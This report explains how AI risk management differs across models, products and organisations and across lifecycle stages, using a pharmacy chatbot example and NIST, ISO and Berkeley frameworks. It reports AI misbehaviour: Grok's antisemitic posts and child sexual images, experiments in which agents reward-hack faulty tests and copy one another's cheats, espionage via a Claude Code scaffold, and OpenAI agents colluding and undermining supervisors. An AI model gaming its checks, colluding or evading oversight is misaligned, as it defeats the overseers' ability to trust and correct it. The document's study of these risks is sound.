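# Applying AI risk management to models, products and organisations across the development lifecycle

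## What are the levels and stages of AI risk management?

AI risk management is the repeated work of identifying, assessing, reducing and monitoring harms AI might cause, and of deciding which remaining risks to accept. Most of its vocabulary comes from older work on computer security and corporate risk. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. A control is any measure that lowers the probability or the severity, such as a filter, an access rule or a review by a second person. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are working, and a risk limit is the most risk of a given kind that an organisation has decided to accept.

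These definitions don't specify what carries the risk. Suppose a pharmacy chain adds an assistant to its phone app, and customers ask it questions such as whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets.

The assistant runs on a model, the trained AI component. Here it is a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to produce more of it. The pharmacy chain rents the model from an AI company, which rents the same model to thousands of other businesses. The product is what the customer uses, which includes the model, the chain's written instructions, a filter for questions about overdoses, access to the official medicine leaflets, and the chat window. Many standards and laws call this an "AI system". The organisation is a company or public body, with its board, staff and policies. This case has two, the AI company upstream and the pharmacy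 chain downstream. The chain also runs one AI tool that forecasts stock and another that screens job applicants, so its board has several products to consider.

Model, product and organisation are the three levels. A level is simply the thing whose risk somebody is managing.

A stage is a point in the lifecycle, and there are seven. In design, the chain decides what the assistant is for, and perhaps that it must never suggest a dose for a child. In training, the AI company produces the model from data, and the chain may later train it a little further on its own material. Testing ranges from automated question sets to a trial run with the chain's own pharmacists. Internal use means only the AI company's own use of its model, before release or without any release, such as when its engineers have the model write their code. Release gives outsiders access to the model or the product. Operation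 is the long period when people use it. Retirement means withdrawing it and deciding what happens to the stored conversations.

The model and the product go through these stages at different times. The model has often been in operation for months before the pharmacy chain starts designing its assistant. When the AI company retires that model, the assistant is still in operation, so the chain has to return to the testing stage with a replacement. To understand what a test covers, one therefore needs to know whether it was done on the model or the product, and when.

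### Where the idea of levels comes from

For decades, organisations managed the security of their computers one system at a time. Ron Ross, who led the working group behind NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011), thought this had left senior managers with a very narrow view. The guide, also known as SP 800-39, sets out a four-part loop for US federal agencies. An organisation first frames risk by stating its assumptions, its constraints, how much risk it will tolerate and which trade-offs it would accept. It then assesses particular risks and responds to each by accepting, avoiding, reducing, sharing or transferring it. Finally, it monitors whether the responses were carried out, whether they work and whether the surrounding conditions have changed.

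NIST spread this loop over three tiers. At the organisation tier, senior leaders frame risk, prioritise activities and allocate funding. At the business-process tier, managers determine what information each process needs and how sensitive it is, and set an architecture that restricts which technologies the systems below may use. At the information-system tier, system owners and security engineers choose and check controls. An authorising official then decides whether the system may run, and later whether it may keep running. Today this would be called a decision gate, a point at which work may not continue until named people have reviewed specified evidence and given approval.

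Information also travels upwards. A weakness that engineers find in one system may exist across the whole organisation, and NIST expected that such a discovery would sometimes lead to a new architecture, or even change how much risk the leaders tolerate.

ISO 31000 (2018), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". ISO adds that the same process can serve at strategic, operational, programme or project level, whereas NIST stressed the different jobs that belong to each tier. The two ideas are compatible, and AI needs both. The pharmacy chain's board and the assistant's engineers each have to identify, assess and respond to risks, but they work from different evidence and have different powers.

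Neither scheme fits AI exactly. NIST's organisation tier matches the organisation level, and its information system tier is close to the product level. The three-level scheme has no level for the business process in between, such as dispensing medicines. NIST's 2011 guide has no tier for the model. It treats suppliers as outside parties whose risks an organisation should identify and exchange information about, which is limited guidance for a component that thousands of organisations share and few can inspect.

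NIST is still refining how risk information flows up to the enterprise level. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST published in October, explains how an enterprise can feed its component organisations' risk registers (running lists of known risks) into one enterprise-wide profile. According to NIST's bulletin announcing the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the purpose is to put technology risks into financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other kinds of risk.

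### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST's main document for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which organisations adopt voluntarily. It has four functions, and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the results each should produce.

Govern covers standing arrangements: policies, training, clear roles, an inventory of the organisation's AI systems, and procedures for phasing systems out safely. It also makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk and includes a contingency plan in case a high-risk third-party system fails. Map establishes the context: who will use the system, for what purpose, under which laws, and who could be harmed. The organisation should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Measure covers testing and tracking, before deployment and regularly afterwards, with help from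 independent assessors or in-house experts who did not build the system. Manage covers acting on the results by ranking the risks, deciding whether to proceed, applying controls, and switching the system off if it does not behave as intended.

NIST expects most organisations to set up Govern, start on Map and then cycle through the functions repeatedly, but it does not require this order. It also warns against treating the list of actions as a checklist.

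According to NIST, Govern applies to all stages of an organisation's risk management, while the other three functions can apply to a specific system at a specific stage. One of the Measure items, for example, requires that a system's residual risk stay within the organisation's tolerance. At the pharmacy chain, the assistant's team cannot make that comparison until somebody has set the tolerance, and if the team set its own, it would have an obvious interest in a generous one. The team also cannot compile an inventory of AI tools in departments it never deals with. Both jobs need people who can see what the whole company is doing and have authority over it.

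By contrast, the pharmacy chain can't usefully map all its AI at once, because the assistant can hurt a patient who acts on a wrong answer, while the screening tool can hurt a job applicant who never learns that software rejected her. Mapping is even harder for the upstream AI company because, as NIST points out, organisations that develop an AI system often lack information about how others may use it.

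Measurement also depends on the stage. NIST cautions that measurements early in the lifecycle may differ from later ones, and that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. Results can differ simply because customers use the assistant far more than testers do. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. A tester who tries 2,000 questions has about a 98% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. If customers then hold two million conversations a year, the chain should expect about 20 dangerous answers a year, even though the assistant's error rate hasn't changed.

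Govern partly overlaps with the other functions. For example, NIST lists documenting the organisation's risk tolerance under Map, and it wants the compliance and evaluation parts of Govern built into the other functions. A "system" can also vary widely in scope. Slides NIST has used to present the framework give as examples one bank's facial recognition for new customers, all the AI tools of a city government, and an entire field such as criminal justice.

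A bigger gap is that NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where organisations cannot settle how much risk is tolerable. This is probably manageable for a pharmacy assistant, because medicine already has norms about acceptable error. But there may be no such norms for a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products.

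### How the Generative AI Profile sorts risks

A NIST "profile" is a version of the framework adapted to one setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, covers AI that produces text, images, sound and similar content. It lists twelve categories of risk, from confabulation (confident false statements) to help with chemical and biological weapons, and describes four ways these risks vary.

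One way to divide AI risk management is by lifecycle stage: design, development, deployment, operation or decommissioning. This report uses seven stages, splitting development into training and testing and adding internal use, which NIST's list does not separate out. Treating internal use as its own stage matters mostly for companies that build powerful models and use them in-house long before customers do.

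Risks also differ in scope. A risk may lie in an individual model or system, in a particular application of it, or in the wider ecosystem beyond any single system or organisation. NIST's example of an ecosystem risk is the "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so tend to make the same mistakes. If most shops in a town screened applicants with one model, a person it wrongly rejected could be shut out of all of them, and no single employer would see anything unusual in its own figures.

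The remaining two are the source of the risk and its time scale. The source may be the model's design, its inputs or outputs, or human behaviour. Some harms occur at once, while others build up over years. NIST adds that measures against model or system risks may differ from those against application or ecosystem risks.

Scope describes where a risk exists, whereas level describes what somebody is managing and therefore who can act on the risk. NIST groups model and system under one scope, although the pharmacy chain can change its system but not the model, and the EU AI Act has separate rules for each. The ecosystem, the widest scope, is larger than any organisation, and no board is accountable for it.

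The name of a risk does not show its scope either. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping its twelve categories into technical risks, misuse by people, and risks to society, and data privacy appears in all three. A model might repeat a patient's details because they were in its training data, or because someone set out to extract them. Different people would have to fix these two problems.

In July 2024, NIST limited the profile to risks with an evidence base and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That limit matters more now than it did then, and the list of risks is probably more dated than the four dimensions.

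### The ISO standards for AI, and NIST's revisions

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published two AI standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which comprises the policies, roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. A certificate is evidence of how the pharmacy chain manages AI, but only indirect evidence of whether its assistant gives safe answers. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it. It adapts the ISO 31000 process to AI and includes an annex relating that process to the AI lifecycle.

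NIST is revising its framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST notes on its web copy of version 1.0. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". SI stands for "super intelligence", which in AI research usually means a machine far more capable than any human, but NIST appears to use it for the whole field. NIST's general topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), modified in September 2026, still has a picture caption that refers to "different areas of AI".

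Under NIST's numbering rules, a new first digit means a major revision, but the diagram released with the draft keeps Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Version 1.0 remains the latest final text while NIST takes comments on the draft. NIST does not seem to have updated the Generative AI Profile. A 2026 version of its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists only the July 2024 edition, alongside an April 2026 concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

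The grid below gives one typical task for each level at each stage, using the pharmacy assistant as an example. The organisation is sometimes the AI company and sometimes the pharmacy chain.

| Stage | Model | Product | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose the abilities to aim for | Choose the task and rule out others | Set risk limits |
| Training | Watch for unexpected abilities | Adapt the model to pharmacy questions, if needed | AI company: approve the training run and protect the model from theft |
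| Testing | Find out what the model can do | Count wrong answers with filters and leaflets in place | Bring in reviewers from outside the team |
| Internal use | Check how the model behaves in the developer's own work | Restrict what in-house tools can reach | AI company: decide which staff may use it, and for what |
| Release | Offer the model to other businesses | Put the assistant in the app | Approve or refuse at the decision gate |
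| Operation | Look for misuse across many customers | Follow up errors and complaints | Compare risks across all products |
| Retirement | Withdraw the model and warn customers | Switch off the assistant and deal with its records | Find out what else depended on it |

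## Why does a recommendation change between model, product and organisation?

Each row of the grid above covers one stage and three jobs, which differ for four reasons. The harm depends on where and how people use the model. A product can do things that its model can't do by itself. Products that each work properly can cause problems together. And the people who know about a risk are often not the people who can act on it.

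### The context of use changes the harm

Suppose the pharmacy chain's AI assistant correctly states the largest safe dose of paracetamol for an adult. A pharmacist can use that answer, but a parent who asks about a feverish toddler without mentioning the child could do serious harm with it. The pharmacy chain can make its assistant ask for the patient's age first, but the AI company sells the same model to thousands of businesses and can't sensibly make it ask everybody's age.

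In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use cases of this kind to make a general argument, mostly about misuse. A phishing email, which lures its reader into opening a malicious page or file, can look exactly like an ordinary work email about a deadline. Only the page or file is malicious, and the model never receives it. To ensure that a model never wrote phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

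They see the same difficulty in two more alarming cases. A person making a biological weapon has to obtain materials, keep cells alive in a laboratory and spread the result, and most of the questions along the way are general ones about synthetic biology. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. In each case the developer must either refuse many innocent users or help some malicious ones, because it can't tell them apart from the conversation alone.

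The essay makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for memorised copyrighted text and for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also exclude bad medical and legal advice, and agree that studying the model makes sense in those cases. Bad medical advice is the main danger of a pharmacy assistant, so the chain could not cite the essay as a reason to skip checking the model's medical accuracy.

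Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images of adults who never consented as another exception, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model lacks the information to determine who consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nude images. Society loses little if a model doesn't produce nudes, but would lose a great deal if it didn't write emails. This suggests that a control belongs in the model if the model has the information needed to apply it, or if society loses little when the model refuses everyone.

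Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor two months later in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). O'Keefe argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements for either side don't help anyone choose. The two positions are fairly close once their exceptions are included, but they differ on the default. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

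### A product can do more than its model

The context argument would hold even if a product had exactly the same abilities as its model, but products often have more. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap between product and model is growing and that it weakens the most common approach to AI safety. The paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

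Model-level governance includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, restricting access to its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and training it to refuse harmful requests. This approach assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. That was a fair assumption while a few companies improved their models mostly by training larger ones. A developer could test the finished model and expect the results to stay roughly accurate.

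The approach can fail in three ways. Developers may fail to bring out an ability that somebody else later discovers, they may find a dangerous ability and be unable to curb it, or the harm from missing a dangerous ability may grow. Goemans and colleagues focus on missed abilities, which they attribute to three types of "non-model gains", or improvements that occur without any advance in the base model.

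Inference gain comes from using more computing power when a model runs. The model might write out a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and combine the attempts. With one such technique, the small model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Anyone can download some models and remove their safeguards, so a criminal who can't get past the safeguards on a leading company's model may be able to buy more computing power for a downloaded one instead.

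Systems gain comes from what a builder puts around the model, such as tools, elaborate instructions, or a scaffold (a program that calls the model repeatedly and passes results from one step to the next). Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent built on a language model to discover a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for espionage.

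As Goemans and colleagues stress, most products don't extend what AI can do in any important way, and developers can already allow for ordinary tools and prompts when they test. The pharmacy assistant is one of these ordinary products. But the exceptions can quickly overturn a risk assessment. In early 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Big Sleep made its discovery later that year, so their judgement is probably out of date.

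Asset gain comes from combining a model with something that its developers and testers don't have. A government could combine a model with undisclosed software flaws, classified weapons protocols or unpublished data on pathogens. Outsiders can't say how large the gain would be, although Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in training computation. The pharmacy chain could produce a smaller gain by connecting its assistant to prescription records. Someone who picked up a customer's phone could then ask which medicines she takes and infer that she has HIV. The AI company can't test for this because it has never had the records.

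Two other capabilities that a model can gain may matter more later. In a robot, a model's wrong output can cause a wrong movement. Today's language models mostly don't learn during use, but if later models learn continually, their weights will keep changing after testing, so a model that was safe at release could become unsafe.

#### Does the base model still set the limit?

Goemans and colleagues want controls on products in addition to controls on models. They raise the objection that a debugger won't turn a poor model into a good hacker, and they concede much of it, since the best-known demonstrations of systems gain, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. But they reply that cheap, widely available models are improving too, so more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if the highest level stays with a few companies.

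The objection and the answer are about different quantities. The company that owns the very best model is still the obvious place to intervene if a harm needs that model, but its tests and filters will miss much of the danger if a mid-range model with good tools is enough. Better base models also make complicated scaffolds more productive. As models improve, then, a developer's tests matter more but cover less of what people will do with the model.

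It is harder to say how much of recent progress comes from outside the model. The paper argues from examples and other researchers' work, and one of its recommendations is to develop better measurements. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind. That company might benefit if others took on more of the responsibility, although the paper does not propose that model developers do less.

They propose that developers test for what somebody with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time. A developer can estimate this, but it can't establish the most a model could ever do. After release, the developer should watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques and then test the model again. The developer may be able to forecast inference gain, which seems to follow fairly regular patterns. Forecasting asset gain is much less promising, because even its present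 size is unknown.

### How Grok failed in July 2025

Builders can also make a product much worse without changing the model. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users tag its account. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic remarks. CBS News reported that it treated a Jewish-sounding surname as a sign of extremism and, when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI froze the account that evening, but Gold noted in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that people could still talk to the bot in a private tab.

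xAI published an explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran experiments to find out which lines had caused the behaviour, and blamed three. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to match the hatred in hateful posts when it should have refused. The company removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI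 apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported, xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model.

Before xAI gave its full explanation, two academics suspected that the problem was in the model. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing of New York University, who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He added that if one prompt was all that had held Grok back, the safeguard was dangerously flimsy. According to Newsday, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, expected a proper fix to require retraining and considered filters and prompt changes superficial. Outsiders can't settle the matter because xAI ran the experiments itself and, as Messing pointed out, nobody outside the company knows what is in the training data.

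Both accounts may be partly right. The update very probably triggered the posts, which began within hours of it. But a model with firmer training might have received the same three lines and still refused to praise Hitler. Calling this a product-level failure means that the change happened in the product and that the product was the place to catch it. Testing the model in June could not have found the problem, because the instructions weren't there. Testing the whole product on 7 July, by giving it some hateful posts to answer, probably would have found it. A filter on outgoing posts might have caught it too, but only after the hateful posts had appeared did xAI announce that it had acted to block hate speech before posting.

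There was also an organisational failure. In May 2025, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt. Twice in two months, new instructions had reached the public without anybody stopping them. An engineer on the product can write a better prompt, but management has to decide who may change a live prompt and who must check changes first.

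The July posts then caused another failure. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that its newer version, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. xAI adjusted the prompt again.

#### One model name, two sets of answers

Grok also provides some of the best outside evidence that a model's name is a poor guide to a product's behaviour. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked over 25 versions of commercial models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim that mainstream biologists reject. In October and early November 2025, Grok 4 on the web gave ratings from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Within two weeks the average had risen to a steady 71, although xAI had documented no new version. Over the same period, the average rating through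 the API, the connection that software developers use, stayed at 24.8.

In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave an average rating of 75 through the API and 5.5 on the web. Thirteen of the fifteen web answers were zero and the other two were 40 and 42, which looks more like a malfunction than a genuine low rating. All the models gave sensible answers to the control questions about basic biology. Scarso and colleagues tested only one kind of pseudo-science, and they couldn't inspect the services, so xAI may have been running different versions under one name. A regulator or a customer would face the same uncertainty. If the pharmacy chain tests a model through the API and then buys a ready-made chat service that uses the "same" model, the test results may not apply to that service.

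In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request, including by undressing children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, estimates that Grok generated and X spread at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The European Commission is investigating. Narayanan and Kapoor had singled out this kind of material as something a model itself should refuse, so the model clearly failed. But the images also appeared directly on a large social network, and no test of an image generator alone would measure how far they could spread.

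### Products that work alone can fail together

An organisation that runs twenty AI products has more risk than an organisation with one because small chances add up. Interactions between AI systems create a separate risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks that arise between several AI agents (models that use tools and take several steps without waiting for a person), where nobody can trace the harm back to a single agent. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in a complicated and tightly connected system can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended.

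Goemans and colleagues list similar effects under "diffusion". One is algorithmic monoculture, which NIST also warns about. Another is a chain of failures among agents trading in a financial market, where one agent's mistake can set off the next.

Until recently, there was little experimental evidence on how groups of current AI agents behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Every agent received a programming problem and some tests for checking its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and allowed agents to write "ABORT" and explain the problem instead. Some agents deliberately wrote code that produced the wrong answer. This is reward hacking,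 which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check had labelled each entry "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%.

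Copying explains only part of the increase in cheating in teams. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. As with Grok, a line or two of instructions changed the behaviour without any change to the model.

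The results on rejection matter most for designing controls. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The reviewer worked very well as a filter on individual submissions, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it also cheated. Adding a line that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance only reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

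Vaid tested how far one agent's cheating could spread in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. In the networks overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share on the first problem to 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked far better if it came before the check had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

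These experiments show that testing an agent alone can be a very poor guide to what it does in a group. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary business. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within one conversation, and the effect nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

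The choice of model also made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is evidence against the claim that safety lies entirely outside the model. But it doesn't establish a reliable ranking of companies, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

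Suppose the pharmacy chain has one agent that forecasts demand, another that orders stock, and a log that both can read. Each team can test its own agent and find nothing wrong. Somebody with authority over both teams has to decide what goes into the log and what counts as approved. Vaid suggests that a system should mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and that honest agents may need a way to reverse an acceptance. It is still unclear whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the spread.

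### Different people have the information and the authority

The AI company knows how it trained the model and can look for misuse across thousands of customers. It can retrain the model or cut off a customer, but it doesn't know which of the pharmacy's patients are pregnant. The assistant's team can find that out and change the assistant's questions, but it can't retrain the model. Of the three, only the chain's management can order the human resources department to stop using the tool that screens job applicants.

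An organisation that has information about a model may still lack a good reason to look for more. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. If a developer finds that its model gives out dangerous information, it can train the model to refuse and avoid bad publicity. But if it builds a powerful hacking tool around the model and the tool works, there may be nothing in the model to fix. The company would then have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, so it is more comfortable not knowing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outside groups to lead this kind of testing and to use the results as an early warning for defenders. They also think that whoever hosts a model should monitor accounts for misuse, since it is easier to detect across hundreds of questions than from any single one.

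Goemans and colleagues turn this division of knowledge and power into four layers of governance, which they would add to the work on models.

| Layer | What it covers | A possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Products built on a model | The maker of a powerful coding agent tests it for dangerous abilities | Finding the few products that matter |
| Entity | Companies that provide models or products | Require an extra review before a model gets much more time to reason | Rules can become box-ticking, and they hardly reach open-weight models |
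| Agent | What agents may do unsupervised, and how they deal with one another | Give each agent an ID and limit what it can access | Tests of groups of agents need to improve |
| Cloud | The data centres that run models | Verify customers and look for unusual computing patterns | Privacy law, contracts, technology and cost |

The layers match the three gains only roughly. A cloud provider might notice somebody running a model for an exceptionally long time, which could indicate inference gain, but it would usually not notice a clever scaffold. The cloud layer is also the least developed of the four. Reading customers' work for signs of weapon-making would conflict with the provider's confidentiality promises, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable.

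#### Can anyone govern thousands of products?

A few companies make the leading models, while a vast number of businesses build products with them. Critics of product-level governance can reasonably ask who will check all those businesses. Chin notes that risk management is less mature downstream of the frontier models, so many of the businesses would be starting with limited risk management practices.

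Goemans and colleagues respond by focusing on products that are significantly more capable than their base model, especially in programming, cybersecurity and AI research. They wouldn't ask the makers of language-learning apps or customer service agents to follow the safety practices of a frontier AI company, at least not beyond what existing laws require. Model developers could help by publishing detailed accounts of what they tested and what the tests don't cover. Goemans and colleagues admit that identifying the relevant companies is difficult, and they don't offer a method.

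This helps with rare and catastrophic dangers, but it leaves out everyday ones. The pharmacy assistant adds no new AI capability, so it would fall outside the group that needs special attention, even though its advice could still poison somebody. Checks on that advice have to come from the pharmacy chain and from the existing rules for medicines and consumer products. The number of products is less of an obstacle for the chain, which has only a few to check and already employs pharmacists.

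Narayanan and Kapoor take another approach, which avoids part of the problem by defending the places where attacks arrive. An email scanner can block a malicious link whether a person or any AI product wrote the email. Goemans and colleagues recommend something similar as a backstop, which they call societal resilience. One of their examples is a US policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers with robust screening. These suppliers can refuse a dangerous order regardless of how the customer came up with it.

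The number of products is also the best argument for putting some controls in the model. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for sexual images of children, every product built on it starts with that protection, even if the product's maker never considered the risk. No downstream business can protect as many products. Some builders will work around the control and some models will lack it, but it achieves a lot for the effort involved. Using the same approach against phishing emails would make the model much less useful to everyone else, so the work of stopping them falls to the companies that run email services and the people who read the emails. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost of this work, but in 2024 they saw no legal way to make them pay.

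## Why does a recommendation change between development, testing, release and use?

When an AI company trains its model to refuse certain requests, most of the products that will run on the model don't exist yet. The company can still change this behaviour easily, but it has to guess what people will do with the model. A year later it has records of millions of real conversations. By then thousands of businesses have built products around the model's behaviour, and almost any change will disrupt some of them.

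For most decisions in AI risk management, developers have better evidence later in a model's life, but by then their decisions are harder to reverse. David Collingridge described the same dilemma for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Advice such as "test for dangerous capabilities" therefore means different things at different stages. Before training there is no model to test, so the developer has to forecast from smaller ones. After release the developer can study how people use the model, but some of them may already have been harmed.

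The pharmacy chain's team can decide in a single design meeting that its assistant won't give doses for children. If the team makes that decision once the assistant is in the app, it has to change the assistant's instructions, test it again, brief the pharmacists and perhaps contact parents who have already had an answer.

Releasing model weights is the extreme case, because anyone may then hold a copy. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer that has released the weights can't shut down the systems other people build with them. A leak has the same effect, though the company didn't choose it.

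How reversible a decision is depends on more than the stage. A company can undo a change to a hosted chatbot in a day, even when millions of people are using it, but a patient can't undo swallowing the wrong dose. It helps to ask separately whether the organisation can reverse its decision and whether anyone can reverse the harm. Testing usually looks safe on both counts because outsiders don't have the model yet, but that assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

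### What the Berkeley profile asks for at each stage

The profile by Barrett and colleagues (the "Berkeley profile") adapts NIST's four functions to general-purpose models. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first version in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. The profile's main readers are the companies that develop the largest models. It also covers research models that a developer never plans to offer to outsiders, because many of the same risks arise for whoever has access.

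The first go/no-go decisions come before a developer commits its money. Barrett and colleagues list high-priority steps that developers should carry out or update at every such decision about a major stage or investment. The developer should identify foreseeable misuse, consider whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, set thresholds for the risk it will tolerate, and track important risks even if it can't yet measure them. They also repeat NIST's advice that development should stop safely when a risk is unacceptable, so stopping must be an option at each decision. Stopping is easier before a training run than after it, when the company has spent the money and wants a return.

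Barrett and colleagues recommend incremental scale-up, in which the developer increases the size of a model in steps and tests it after each one. Training a very large model all at once would give the developer no warning of problems before the model was finished. A well-known worry about incremental scale-up is that large models sometimes have abilities that smaller ones seemed to lack entirely. Barrett and colleagues cite research suggesting that some of these apparent jumps in ability come from the way people measure it.

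Suppose a test gives a point only for completing all ten steps of a task. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each one right half the time will pass about 0.1% of attempts. At 80% accuracy per step it will pass 11%, and at 95%, 60%. The pass rate appears to jump, but a developer that recorded the individual steps would see steady progress and have more time to respond. Tests on small models still can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to measure, or behaviour that emerges only when agents work for a long time with real tools.

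Release can happen in steps too. A developer may first give a few outsiders access through its own servers, watch what happens, and then admit more. Barrett and colleagues want developers that plan to publish a model's weights to do a staged release first, so that the model gets real use while they can still withdraw it. They see great value in openness, partly because outside researchers can find flaws, but they argue that developers can provide much of that value in other ways, such as supervised access or the release of smaller, less capable models.

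Once a model is in operation, the developer should monitor it for anomalies and be able to switch it off. Barrett and colleagues also draw on NIST's suggestion that organisations practise their response to incidents and measure how long it takes. The pharmacy chain could run a drill in which staff switch off the assistant on a busy Saturday, to check who has the password needed to do it.

Barrett and colleagues' profile doesn't try to cover everything a developer needs to know about securing its own networks and other computer systems. It also leaves AI agents largely to later work, and the Berkeley centre has since published a separate 55-page profile for them. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that the newer profile identifies real risks, including agents that collude or undermine their supervisors, but argues that its controls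 assume those things won't happen. Agents at OpenAI colluded and undermined their supervisors four months after the article appeared in March 2026.

### What evidence can each decision gate have?

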